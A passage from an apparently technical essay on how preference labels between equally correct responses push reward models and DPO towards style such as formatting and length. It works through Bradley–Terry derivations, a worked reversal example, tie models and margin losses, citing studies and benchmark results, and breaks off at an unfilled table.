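More careful checking reduces the problem. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o picked the accurate answer 63% of the time when a short prompt asked only for the better text. It did so 78% of the time with a longer prompt that also told it to write its own answer for comparison, and 81% of the time with the short prompt and a tool that checked facts by web search. So the share of pairs that seem equal depends on the rater and the time available, as well as on the responses.

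Choosing by style does more damage when two responses only seem equally correct than when they are. If both are correct, the rater still picks a correct response, but if the rater missed an error in one of them, style can lead the rater to pick the incorrect one.

### When the deciding difference is a good reason

People may prefer one correct answer to another for good reasons, such as a clearer presentation, a sounder method or a fuller explanation. HelpSteer2 annotators who chose the clearer of two correct responses were following NVIDIA's guidelines. A regression that counts headers and bold text can't distinguish an answer that is easier to follow from one that is only decorated.

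Some details of the French votes look like a preference for usefulness. Bold text was associated with 39% higher odds of winning for advice and 35% for summaries, where readers often scan for the main point, but had no clear benefit for translations. Code blocks helped answers to coding requests and hurt pieces of writing. Extra length mattered far more among short answers (44.6% higher odds per standard deviation) than among long ones (6.3%), as one would expect if the first additions supply missing content and later ones repeat it. Zilinskas and colleagues treat the split by task as exploratory because they used simple keyword rules to identify the tasks.

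In *RSI Arena*, the model with the lowest rating in the first round wrote answers with a median length of 61 tokens. After its agent studied the votes and retrained it, the median rose to 508 tokens, and its rating gap to a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35. These ratings use style control, which adjusts for length, so the new answers were probably better as well as longer, unless the adjustment was too weak to remove the whole effect of such a large change.

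Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting a ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to independent tests of ability. They compared rankings of 38 models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment. On all seven benchmarks they tried, the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less well than the raw one, although none of the differences was statistically clear. This undercuts the idea that style control simply removes error, since removing error should have improved the agreement. It doesn't show that formatting makes an answer better, because the companies that build the most capable models may also train them to format more.

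Other results fit better with the view that style is decoration. In the French data, the advantage of bold text fell from 15.8% in single-turn conversations to 3.1% in longer ones, while the advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Bold text is visible before anyone starts reading, so its appeal may fade as people engage with the content. But users chose whether to continue a conversation, and those who did may differ from the rest. The preference for slow loading in Showdown is also hard to defend as a judgement of quality, unless slower models did answer better.

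Asking raters for their reasons wouldn't settle what decided their choice. Slovic interviewed some of his participants about the two typists, and one who preferred the neater typist called that typist more intelligent, then more imaginative. She kept finding new advantages despite repeated reminders from the interviewer that the two were equal. A rater who likes a solution's layout could similarly describe the solution as more rigorous.

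A better test would change the style and keep the content fixed. LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and Zilinskas and colleagues still call for such an experiment. For the vacuum-cleaner problem, researchers could write one solution and show it with and without headings and bold text, so that the votes measure only the effect of formatting. To test whether the formatting is useful, they could give each version to a separate group of readers and ask them to solve a similar problem or find a planted mistake. If people prefer the formatted version but do no better with it, the formatting isn't useful, at least for that task.

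To test for a preference about method, researchers could put the arithmetic and algebraic solutions into the same plain layout at about the same length and see whether the original preference remains. To test for a preference about explanation, they could add a justification to each step of one copy and pad another to the same length by repeating the question. A rater who values explanation should prefer only the copy with justifications. In all of these tests, raters should also mark whether they think each solution is correct, so that researchers can check their marks against an answer key and exclude choices that rest on a missed error.

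## What does a reward model learn from pairs of equal correctness?

Whatever leads a rater to prefer one of two correct answers, training turns that preference into a reward gap. A deliberately simple reward model makes it possible to see which parts of the score produce the gap:

$$r = a\,c + b_1 s_1 + \dots + b_n s_n.$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and each $s_k$ is a style feature, such as 1 if the response has headings and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts the correctness weight $a$ and the style weights $b_k$. Each style weight is how much the score changes when only its feature changes. Features of method could be added to the sum in the same way.

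### One pair, one training step

For a single pair, let $\Delta c$ and $\Delta s_k$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The reward gap is $g = a\,\Delta c + \sum_k b_k\,\Delta s_k$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(g)$. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = -\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\Delta c, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_k} = -\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\,\Delta s_k.$$

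The factor $1-\sigma(g)$ is the probability the model assigned to the response the rater rejected. When both responses are equally correct, $\Delta c = 0$, so the derivative with respect to the correctness weight is zero and only the style weights change.

When all weights are zero, the model gives each of the two vacuum-cleaner solutions a 50% chance of being chosen. If the formatted one is chosen, a gradient step of size 0.1 adds 0.05 to each of the weights for headings and bold text and leaves $a$ unchanged. The same happens if both solutions are wrong.

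Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive the equivalent result for DPO in *Selective Tie Learning*. They use a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two responses differ only in features that shouldn't affect the preference, the gradient is zero for the weights on all other features.

The derivation above is exact only for a score with separate weights for correctness and style, and a neural network doesn't keep these separate. If it uses one internal feature to detect both sound reasoning and a neat layout, training on a pair of correct answers can also change how it scores correctness.

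### Raters who add correctness and style

Suppose raters choose as the formula assumes, following the Bradley–Terry model with a true correctness weight $a^*$ and true style weights $b_k^*$. At those weights, the model's predicted probability for every pair equals the actual probability, so the expected gradient is zero on mixed pairs and on equal-correctness pairs separately. Changing the proportions of the two kinds of pairs therefore can't change the solution.

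This is a special case of a result by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that if the model can express a score that reproduces the preference probabilities in the data, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss recovers those probabilities for essentially every pair the data compares.

More equal-correctness pairs make the estimate of the style weight more precise. Suppose correctness has weight $a^* = 2.2$ and the only style feature, formatting, has weight $b^* = 0.2$, so that raters pick the formatted one of two correct answers 55% of the time. A label carries more information when the outcome is less predictable, and a choice between two correct answers is much less predictable here than a choice between a right answer and a wrong one. Each equal-correctness pair therefore carries nearly three times as much information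 about the style weight as a mixed pair. As the number of pairs grows, the estimate converges to 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.02 at 10,000 equal-correctness pairs and about 0.01 at 40,000.

If the labelling budget is fixed, pairs of equally correct responses replace mixed pairs, in which only one response is correct. Only mixed pairs give direct evidence about the correctness weight $a$, so the estimate of $a$ becomes less precise. But this doesn't systematically bias the reward model towards style. With enough data, a well-presented wrong answer outscores a plain right one only if raters would choose the wrong answer more often than not.

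### Raters who look at correctness first

A lexicographic rater, who uses style only when correctness is tied, has no single style weight.

No score can reproduce those choices, however large the network that computes it. Consider a formatted right answer, a plain right answer, a formatted wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. The gap between the first and the last has to equal the sum of the gaps along the way:

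$$\underbrace{r(\text{formatted right}) - r(\text{plain right})}_{\text{equal correctness}} + \underbrace{r(\text{plain right}) - r(\text{formatted wrong})}_{\text{mixed}} + \underbrace{r(\text{formatted wrong}) - r(\text{plain wrong})}_{\text{equal correctness}}.$$

If right answers beat wrong ones 90% of the time regardless of style, the total gap and the middle term are both $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so the two equal-correctness terms must add up to zero. But the raters prefer the formatted answer in both of those pairs, so both terms should be positive.

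Training still returns a score when no score can reproduce the preferences exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that this score's predicted probabilities are the closest possible to the real ones on average, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) and each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They checked this with synthetic preferences that no score could reproduce. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the ones predicted, but their predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when a score could fit the preferences.

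Because the compromise weights pairs by frequency, it depends on the share of equal-correctness pairs. Call that share $t$.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct response wins 90% of the time in mixed pairs, regardless of style, and the rater always chooses by style in equal-correctness pairs. Each of three style features independently favours one response or the other with equal probability. Ties are impossible with three features, so the rater always picks the response that more of them favour.

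By symmetry, the three features get the same weight $b$. In a mixed pair, let $S$ be the number of features that favour the correct response minus the number that favour the wrong one. $S$ takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The reward gap in favour of the correct response is $a + bS$. In an equal-correctness pair, the winner leads by three features a quarter of the time and by one feature otherwise.

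With unlimited data, the best $a$ and $b$ are where both derivatives of the average loss are zero. For $a$, this gives

$$\tfrac18\,\sigma(a+3b) + \tfrac38\,\sigma(a+b) + \tfrac38\,\sigma(a-b) + \tfrac18\,\sigma(a-3b) = 0.9.$$

The model's average predicted chance that the correct response wins a mixed pair must equal the actual rate. The share $t$ doesn't appear, because equal-correctness pairs have no gradient on $a$. For $b$, after cancelling common factors, the condition is

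$$(1-t)\big[\sigma(a+3b)-\sigma(a-3b)+\sigma(a+b)-\sigma(a-b)\big] = 2t\big[\sigma(-b)+\sigma(-3b)\big].$$

The right side is the upward pull of the equal-correctness pairs, where the response with more features always wins. The left side is the resistance of the mixed pairs, where style says nothing about the winner and a positive $b$ only makes the predictions worse. Solving the two equations numerically gives these fits:

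| Share of equal-correctness pairs, $t$ | Correctness weight, $a$ | Three style features together, $3b$ | Predicted chance that a correct answer with no features beats a wrong answer with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 71% |
| 0.50 | 3.38 | 3.32 | 51% |
| 0.75 | 5.26 | 6.03 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 8.01 | 9.27 | 22% |

The raters' actual rate in the last column is 90% in every row. At $t \approx 0.52$, the fit has $a \approx 3.47$ and $b \approx 1.16$, so $a = 3b$ and the wrong answer with all three features scores the same as the correct answer with none. Above that share, the wrong answer scores higher. A share near 0.52 is realistic, since at least half of all pairs sampled independently from one model should match in correctness.

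The correctness weight $a$ also rises, although equal-correctness pairs don't change it directly. A larger $b$ makes the scores in mixed pairs vary more with style, and unfavorable style differences lower the average prediction more than favorable ones raise it. $a$ must therefore rise to keep that average at 90%. Above the threshold, $3b$ is still larger than $a$.

An additive score could have ranked these answers perfectly. Any positive $b$ with $a > 3b$ puts every correct answer above every wrong one and uses style only to order the rest. But the loss depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking. With $a = 10$ and $b = 3$, for example, a correct response with all three features leads a wrong one with none by 19, and each of the 10% of labels that favor the wrong response would add about 19 to the loss. The trained weights avoid that kind of overconfidence, and as a result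 they rank one mixed pair in eight wrongly.

### Why the reversal stops at 93.75%

The threshold depends on how reliably raters pick the correct answer. If correct responses win 80% of mixed pairs, the reversal begins at about $t = 0.37$. If they win 93%, it begins at about 0.67, and if they win more than 93.75%, it never occurs.

The first condition explains the limit. Suppose the wrong answer with all three features scored at least as high as the correct answer with none. The model would then give the correct answer at most a 50% chance in that match-up, which makes up one eighth of the mixed pairs. Even if it predicted a certain win for the correct answer in the other seven eighths, its average prediction could be no higher than

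$$\tfrac78 \times 1 + \tfrac18 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{15}{16} = 93.75\%.$$

The first condition requires that average to match the actual win rate. If correct responses win 95% of mixed pairs, a reversal would violate the condition. Adding equal-correctness pairs doesn't change this, because the condition doesn't contain $t$.

The 93.75% limit applies to three features, so it isn't a safe level of rater accuracy in general. With one feature the limit is 75%, and with five it is about 98.4%. The limit rises with the number of features because a wrong answer is less likely to have all of them while the correct one has none, so the model loses less overall by getting that case wrong.

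The reversal also depends on the additive form. A more flexible model could score every combination of features separately. The average of 90% would then have to hold within the match-ups between answers with all three features and answers with none. There are two such mixed match-ups, equally common, and neither prediction can exceed 100%, so neither can fall below 80%, and the plain correct answer would stay ahead. This model still couldn't reproduce the raters' choices, for the reason shown by the four answers above, but its errors would be smaller. Real reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum, though they share what they learn about headings across many kinds of answer. The example therefore shows what the loss can do, not what any particular model does.

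### When the mix of pairs changes the answer

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, call a fitted quantity well specified if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. The style weight is well specified for additive raters, because its limit is the same at every $t$ between 0 and 1. It isn't for the lexicographic raters in the example, because mixed pairs alone would give a style weight of zero, and equal-correctness pairs alone would make it grow without bound.

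A developer with an answer key could check this by fitting the style weights separately on mixed pairs and equal-correctness pairs. If the two sets of weights differ by more than sampling error, a single additive score does not describe the raters correctly, and the mix of pairs is affecting the result. Most raters are probably somewhere between the additive and lexicographic cases, since even a lexicographic rater who misses an error will judge a mixed pair on style.

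The style weight $b$ grows without limit because of the assumption that raters always choose the response with more features. The same difficulty arises in health economics, where *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* warns that a logistic model can't properly represent people who always make the same choice when one option involves death. The more such people a survey includes, the more biased the estimated value of a living state relative to death. With preference labels, occasional random choices would keep $b$ finite, but it would still be large if raters are consistent about style.

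The mix of pairs can change a ranking even when raters follow Bradley–Terry. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and near its starting point DPO can only assign the three responses rewards of $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, the fit makes $\alpha$ positive because the first is better, and this puts the second response, which is the best, in last place. The error here comes from the policy's limited form rather than the raters' habits, but in both cases the model cannot match all the preferences, so minimising the loss favours the most common comparisons.

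A third source is disagreement among raters. In one example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one response's share of the sampled data from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses DPO's preference between two other responses, even with complete coverage and infinite data.

One remedy would be a reward model that matches how the raters choose. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) replaces the single score with several reward functions in order of priority. For each function, it gives the probability that one option is significantly better than the other, significantly worse, or not significantly different. Correctness could come first and style second, so the two would not have to be weighted against each other in a sum. But most methods of training a policy require a single number.

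### Two sources of weight on style

The worked example assumes that style and correctness are unrelated. In real data they often go together, for instance when a stronger model makes fewer errors and also uses more formatting. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse the general case for DPO. They divide features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which may correlate with preferences in the training data but shouldn't influence the policy.

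Let $\Delta\phi$ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, let $\mu$ be its average over the data, and let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$. The entries of $\Sigma$ record how much each feature varies within pairs and which features vary together. At the start of training, the policy gives each response in a pair the same implicit reward, so every pair has the same weight of one half, and the first step simply follows $\mu$. As the gaps grow, Moya and colleagues replace the logistic curve with its tangent at zero, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac z4$. The gradient becomes

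$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta,$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference policy. Setting it to zero gives the equilibrium $\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$. With one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight is

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

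The first term in the numerator is mean bias, which arises when chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The second is correlation leakage, which arises when the spurious feature varies with the causal one. Some of the weight meant for the causal feature then goes to the spurious feature, and this weight can be positive or negative. By Theorem 4.1, the spurious weight at this equilibrium is "generically" nonzero if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero. Mean bias and correlation leakage are properties of the data distribution, so more data from the same source doesn't remove the spurious weight.

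The word "generically" is needed because the two terms can cancel. In one important case, every pair is mixed and raters ignore length. Suppose correct responses win 55% of the time and are the longer response in 80% of pairs. Counting each difference as 1 or −1, $\mu_c = 0.1$, $\Sigma_{cs} = 0.6$ and $\mu_s = 0.06$, because winners are slightly more often correct and therefore slightly more often longer. The numerator is $0.06 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0$, so length gets no weight even though it predicts the winner.

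This agrees with the additive case when the true style weight is zero. If raters follow Bradley–Terry and respond only to the causal features, and the reward model has access to those features, correlation alone doesn't produce a preference for style. Such a preference could arise if raters respond to style, if their choices don't fit Bradley–Terry, or if the reward model can't recognise correctness and uses style as a substitute.

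The theorem requires a log-linear policy with fixed features, an invertible $\Sigma$ and reward gaps small enough for the tangent to be a good approximation. The setup also includes an invariance assumption, under which changing the spurious features while holding the causal ones fixed leaves human preferences unchanged. If correctness is the causal feature, that assumption fails on every pair that raters decide by style, because adding headings to one of two correct answers changes which one they choose.

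The equilibrium formula still holds despite this failure, because it depends only on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, not on the reason for the labels. Raters who settle equal-correctness pairs by style raise $\mu_s$ directly. The resulting weight is hard to call spurious because it reflects a real preference, and a developer has to decide separately whether the policy should share that preference. Moya and colleagues also propose adding tied pairs with random labels to the training data as a remedy.

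In the worked example, style and correctness are independent, so the formula gives no leakage. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1.6 on correctness and $t$ on each style feature. The reversal should therefore begin at $t = 1.6/3 \approx 0.53$, close to the exact value of 0.52.

The agreement is partly luck, because the gaps in the example are too large for the tangent approximation. If correct responses win 95% of mixed pairs, the formula predicts a reversal at $t = 0.6$, but the exact fit has none at any share. The approximation is a straight line that can predict chances above 100%, so it ignores the ceiling that produces the 93.75% limit. In tests on log-linear models, Moya and colleagues found that the formula matched the learned weights when gaps were small and became less accurate as they grew, until they added higher-order terms.

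The approximation is most reliable in the first training steps, which in the example favour style more than the final fit does. Starting from zero, the correctness weight grows in proportion to $0.8(1-t)$ and the three style weights together in proportion to $1.5t$. When $t$ exceeds about 0.35, the wrong answer with all three features therefore scores higher from the first step. For shares between 0.35 and 0.52, training to the minimum of the loss would eventually give the correct answer the higher score, so a developer who stopped early could be left with the wrong ranking.

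## What do tie labels and margins change?

Raters who choose between equally correct responses by style can pull a reward model towards style, even when they are allowed to declare a tie. A tie label means that neither response is better overall, so a rater who likes headings will still mark the formatted vacuum-cleaner solution as better. That pair enters the data as an ordinary preference, so rules for ties don't apply to it.

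*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example of a real tie from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Few raters would care which one they got, and a reward model learns almost nothing about style from a label on this pair.

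A method of handling ties or weak preferences therefore helps only if it reduces the influence of pairs like the first one, which a rater decided by style.

### Forced choices, discarded pairs and split labels

The simplest way to handle ties is to forbid them. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators choose between two responses and then grade the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last grade is close to a tie, but the annotator has still picked a winner. In Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both unsafe in 35%, so in 82% of pairs the annotators had to choose between responses in the same safety class.

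Forcing a choice does little harm if undecided raters flip a coin. Suppose the model currently favours one response by a reward gap of $g$. A label for that response has a derivative of $-(1-\sigma(g))$ with respect to the gap, and a label for the other has $\sigma(g)$. The average is

$$\sigma(g) - \tfrac12,$$

which is positive when $g$ is positive and negative when $g$ is negative. Over many coin flips, training therefore moves the gap towards zero. If raters consult style instead of a coin, the labels all point the same way and the gap grows.

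NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer2 told annotators to prefer the shorter of two responses if they considered them tied in every other respect. Following this rule turned a tie into a label about length, though it favored short answers, whereas the usual preference is for long ones. Wang and colleagues also found that some annotators wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal, which the form gave them no way to record.

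Another option is to discard weak pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all its preference data except samples with similar responses. For DPO, Meta kept only pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better", according to a passage quoted in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

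Dropping pairs with the lower grades removes a style-decided pair only if the rater gave it one of those grades. If the rater called the formatted solution "better", the pair stays in with full weight. A filter that removes pairs of similar-looking responses would do less, because it would keep solutions with the same content and very different layouts, and a model learns the most about layout from those pairs. Llama 3's annotators also edited some chosen responses to improve them, and Meta ranked the edited version above the original. Where the original was correct, this should have added a both-correct pair with a clear winner.

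Discarding pairs can still improve a reward model overall. When Wang and colleagues put back the 10% of HelpSteer2 pairs they had discarded because annotators' grades were far apart, their best model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. But that filter only removes pairs on which annotators disagree, so it won't remove pairs on which they agree because they share a taste for headings.

A developer can also keep the tie and split the label. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs and stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which gives the loss

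$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-g).$$

With a tie label, the derivative of the loss is again $\sigma(g)-\tfrac12$, which is the average of the derivatives for the two opposite labels, without the noise of coin flips. The loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. In tests where a program with access to the true reward replaced the human, two Atari clips often both had a reward of zero, and the program labeled them a tie. Christiano and colleagues note that such ties are informative as long as they aren't too common.

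In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make careless mistakes even on easy comparisons. This assumption matters more for style. The predicted chance of preferring the first response becomes $0.9\,\sigma(g) + 0.05$, which stays between 5% and 95%.

The allowance for random answers would have prevented the reversal in the earlier worked example, where raters pick the correct answer in 90% of mixed pairs. Without it, weights that scored every correct answer far above every wrong one gave too high a loss, because a single label for a wrong answer could add about 19. With the allowance, no label can add more than $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$, and these weights have an average loss of about 0.346 on mixed pairs. That average would be at least 0.371 if the wrong answer with all three features scored at least as high as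 the correct answer with none. Equal-correctness pairs can't offset the difference, because large style weights with an even larger correctness weight already fit them as well as possible. The plain correct answer therefore scores higher than the formatted wrong one at any share of equal-correctness pairs. The style weights still grow without limit, though, so when both answers are correct, the formatted one outscores the plain one by at least as much as before.

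### Models that predict ties

Splitting a label fits a tie into a model that has no place for one. Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry make the tie a third outcome with its own probability. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences, so they declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold $\alpha$. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, which is at least 1, the probabilities are

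$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(g-\alpha)\,\sigma(-g-\alpha).$$

Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of the two win probabilities to stay the same as in Bradley–Terry and the tie probability to be proportional to their geometric mean. This leads to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}+2\nu e^{-g/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-g/2}}{1+e^{-g}+2\nu e^{-g/2}}.$$

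Here $\nu$ can be any number from zero up. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible, at $\nu = 1$ for Rao–Kupper and $\nu = 0$ for Davidson. Chen and colleagues chose the values that make equally good responses tie half the time, which are 3 and 1. A plot of tie probability against the reward gap is then a symmetric hill with its peak at zero, and the Davidson hill has much wider slopes:

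| Reward gap | Chance of a tie, Rao–Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 42% | 47% |
| 2 | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 9% |

When a rater declares a tie, training raises the tie probability, which means moving the gap towards the top of the hill. Under Rao–Kupper, the derivative of the loss $-\log P(\text{tie})$ with respect to $g$ is

$$\sigma(\alpha+g) - \sigma(\alpha-g).$$

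The derivative of the tie loss is zero at $g=0$ and has the same sign as the gap $g$ elsewhere, so a gradient step always shrinks the gap. At a gap of 2, the derivative is 0.67, compared with 0.38 for a split label and 0.23 for Davidson's model. If headings alone had produced that gap, a tie label would lower the weight on headings.

A strict preference has the opposite effect, and Rao–Kupper makes that effect stronger. When the two scores are equal, a strict label has a derivative of size 0.5 under Bradley–Terry and 0.75 under Rao–Kupper with $\nu=3$, because a rater who could have declared a tie and didn't has revealed a larger difference. So if the rater marks the formatted vacuum-cleaner solution as better, its headings gain more weight than in a model without ties. Under Davidson, the first step is the same as under Bradley–Terry.

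Chen and colleagues tested both formulas in DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence from a language model and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference. They used the versions with the highest and lowest scores as a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of online posts, they trained a model with DPO on all the data, then took the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as the tie.

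Treating the tied pairs as strict preferences in ordinary DPO made the trained models perform worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. Training with either tie formula roughly matched the performance of DPO on the clear pairs alone and kept the models closer to the reference. This closeness is expected mathematically, because a zero gap in DPO means that the policy has kept the reference model's relative probabilities for the two responses.

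The effect carried over to new sentences. With $\beta=0.1$ and the Rao–Kupper rule, the model trained only on clear pairs recognised 87.1% of new clear pairs but only 33.1% of new ties. The model trained with ties and the Rao–Kupper loss recognised 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties. Training with ties also reduced the standard deviation of the reward gap on new ties from 13.2 to 1.3. Without it, DPO had learned strong preferences in one direction or the other between translations of nearly equal quality.

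Some of those translations must have differed in wording or tone, so the training may have reduced the influence of style, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure that. Their ties came from automatic scores rather than from people, who could have noticed a difference and preferred one translation. An automatic correctness check could likewise score two differently formatted solutions as a tie, which is the idea behind adding tied pairs on purpose.

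### What forcing a choice does to the gap

Liu and colleagues asked what happens if raters really follow the Rao–Kupper model but a form without a tie option makes them flip a coin. Each response then wins its own strict preferences plus half the ties. If a Bradley–Terry model fits these forced choices perfectly, its gap $\hat g$ is related to the true gap $g$ by

$$\hat g = g + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-g}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-g}}.$$

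The logarithm always has the opposite sign to $g$, so the fitted gap is too close to zero. The additive raters in the previous part had true weights of 0.2 on formatting and 2.2 on correctness. With $\nu=3$, forced coin flips shrink these to 0.15 and 1.79. A model that handles ties properly restores both, so it better estimates what raters like, including how much they like formatting.

In a simulation with a known reward, Liu and colleagues found that the tie model recovered gaps more accurately than Bradley–Terry. They then tried to correct the bias in HH-RLHF, which has no tie labels. A very small language model trained with their correction picked the preferred response 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.3% for plain DPO. It isn't clear that this gain came from removing the bias. The method subtracts the logarithmic term from the learned gap before computing the loss, but the formula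 implies that the term should be added to make the learned gap match the true one.

They also made tie labels by asking two language models whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2%). If those labels are roughly right, a special loss for ties would not apply to about 98% or more of the dataset, including nearly every pair that raters decided by style.

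With so few ties, Liu and colleagues trained on smaller samples in which they could raise the share of tied pairs. Their tie-aware version of DPO beat ordinary DPO by more as the share rose, and by the most when every pair was a tie. DPO training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every gap is zero. The tie loss has no gradient at a gap of zero, so a policy trained only on ties should not change. In the all-ties case, the comparison was therefore between an unchanged model and one that ordinary DPO had trained on near-arbitrary winners. The unchanged model's better performance is a good reason not to train on such pairs as strict preferences, but it doesn't show that the tie-aware model learned anything from them.

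### Margins

Strict preferences carry one more piece of information that could help, which is how strong they are. *Llama 2* puts it into the reward-model loss as a margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

Meta used a large margin when annotators saw a clear difference and a smaller one when they found the responses similar. With a margin of $m$, the chosen response's score has to lead by $m$ before its predicted chance of winning reaches one half, so training keeps widening the gap for longer. If 70% of raters prefer one kind of response to another, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 0.85 without a margin and 1.43 with a margin of 1.

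When every pair has the same margin, this is the Rao–Kupper loss for strict preferences, with $m$ in place of $\alpha$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the fixed-margin version as a common extension of reward-model training. A fixed margin doesn't depend on how strongly the rater preferred one response to the other.

In Meta's tests, graded margins improved the helpfulness reward model mainly on pairs of clearly different responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta later removed the margin term because the improvement diminished as the amount of data grew.

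The most direct comparison of ways to use preference strength comes from Wang and colleagues, who numbered HelpSteer2's grades 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They trained reward models with the plain loss, with the grade as a margin, and with a scaled loss that multiplies the plain loss by the grade:

$$-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Scaling works like repeating a pair $m$ times in the data. It gives strong preferences more weight without requiring a particular gap. Suppose annotators graded the difference as $m = 3$. If the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of only 1, the plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a large loss on a correct ranking could push the model away from it. If the model instead puts the rejected response ahead by 3, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15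 compared with 6.00 for the margin loss.

They trained each version twice, starting once from an ordinary language model and once from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores. The table shows percentages on RewardBench, where Chat-Hard compares good responses with great ones and Reasoning compares correct and incorrect mathematics and code.

| Starting point and loss | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
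|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Language model, margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Language model, scaled | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness model, plain | 92.7 | 82.9 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness model, margin | 93.0 | 83.8 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness model, scaled | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |

The scaled loss has the best overall score from both starting points. On Reasoning, the category closest to a test of correctness, the plain loss scored highest from one starting point and the scaled loss from the other. Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score in each case, so differences of a point or less may not mean much. When they used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting language models scored almost the same on Arena Hard, a test built from difficult user prompts (52.8, 52.6 and 52.9).

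Other attempts to enforce a gap have not done better. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared the plain Bradley–Terry loss with seven alternatives on their own data. On RewardBench, the plain loss averaged 93.8, a hinge loss that stops widening the gap once it reaches a set margin averaged 93.3, and a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin averaged 92.3.

None of these comparisons separates style from correctness, so the worked example is more useful for that. Suppose the two responses are equally correct in 60% of pairs. In the rest, only one is correct, and raters always grade it "much better", as NVIDIA's guidelines ask. The table gives the combined weight of the three style features as a percentage of the correctness weight. Above 100%, a wrong answer with all three features outscores a correct answer with none. The columns differ in how strong a preference raters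 record when they choose by style.

| Treatment | Graded "slightly better" | Graded "better" | Graded "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
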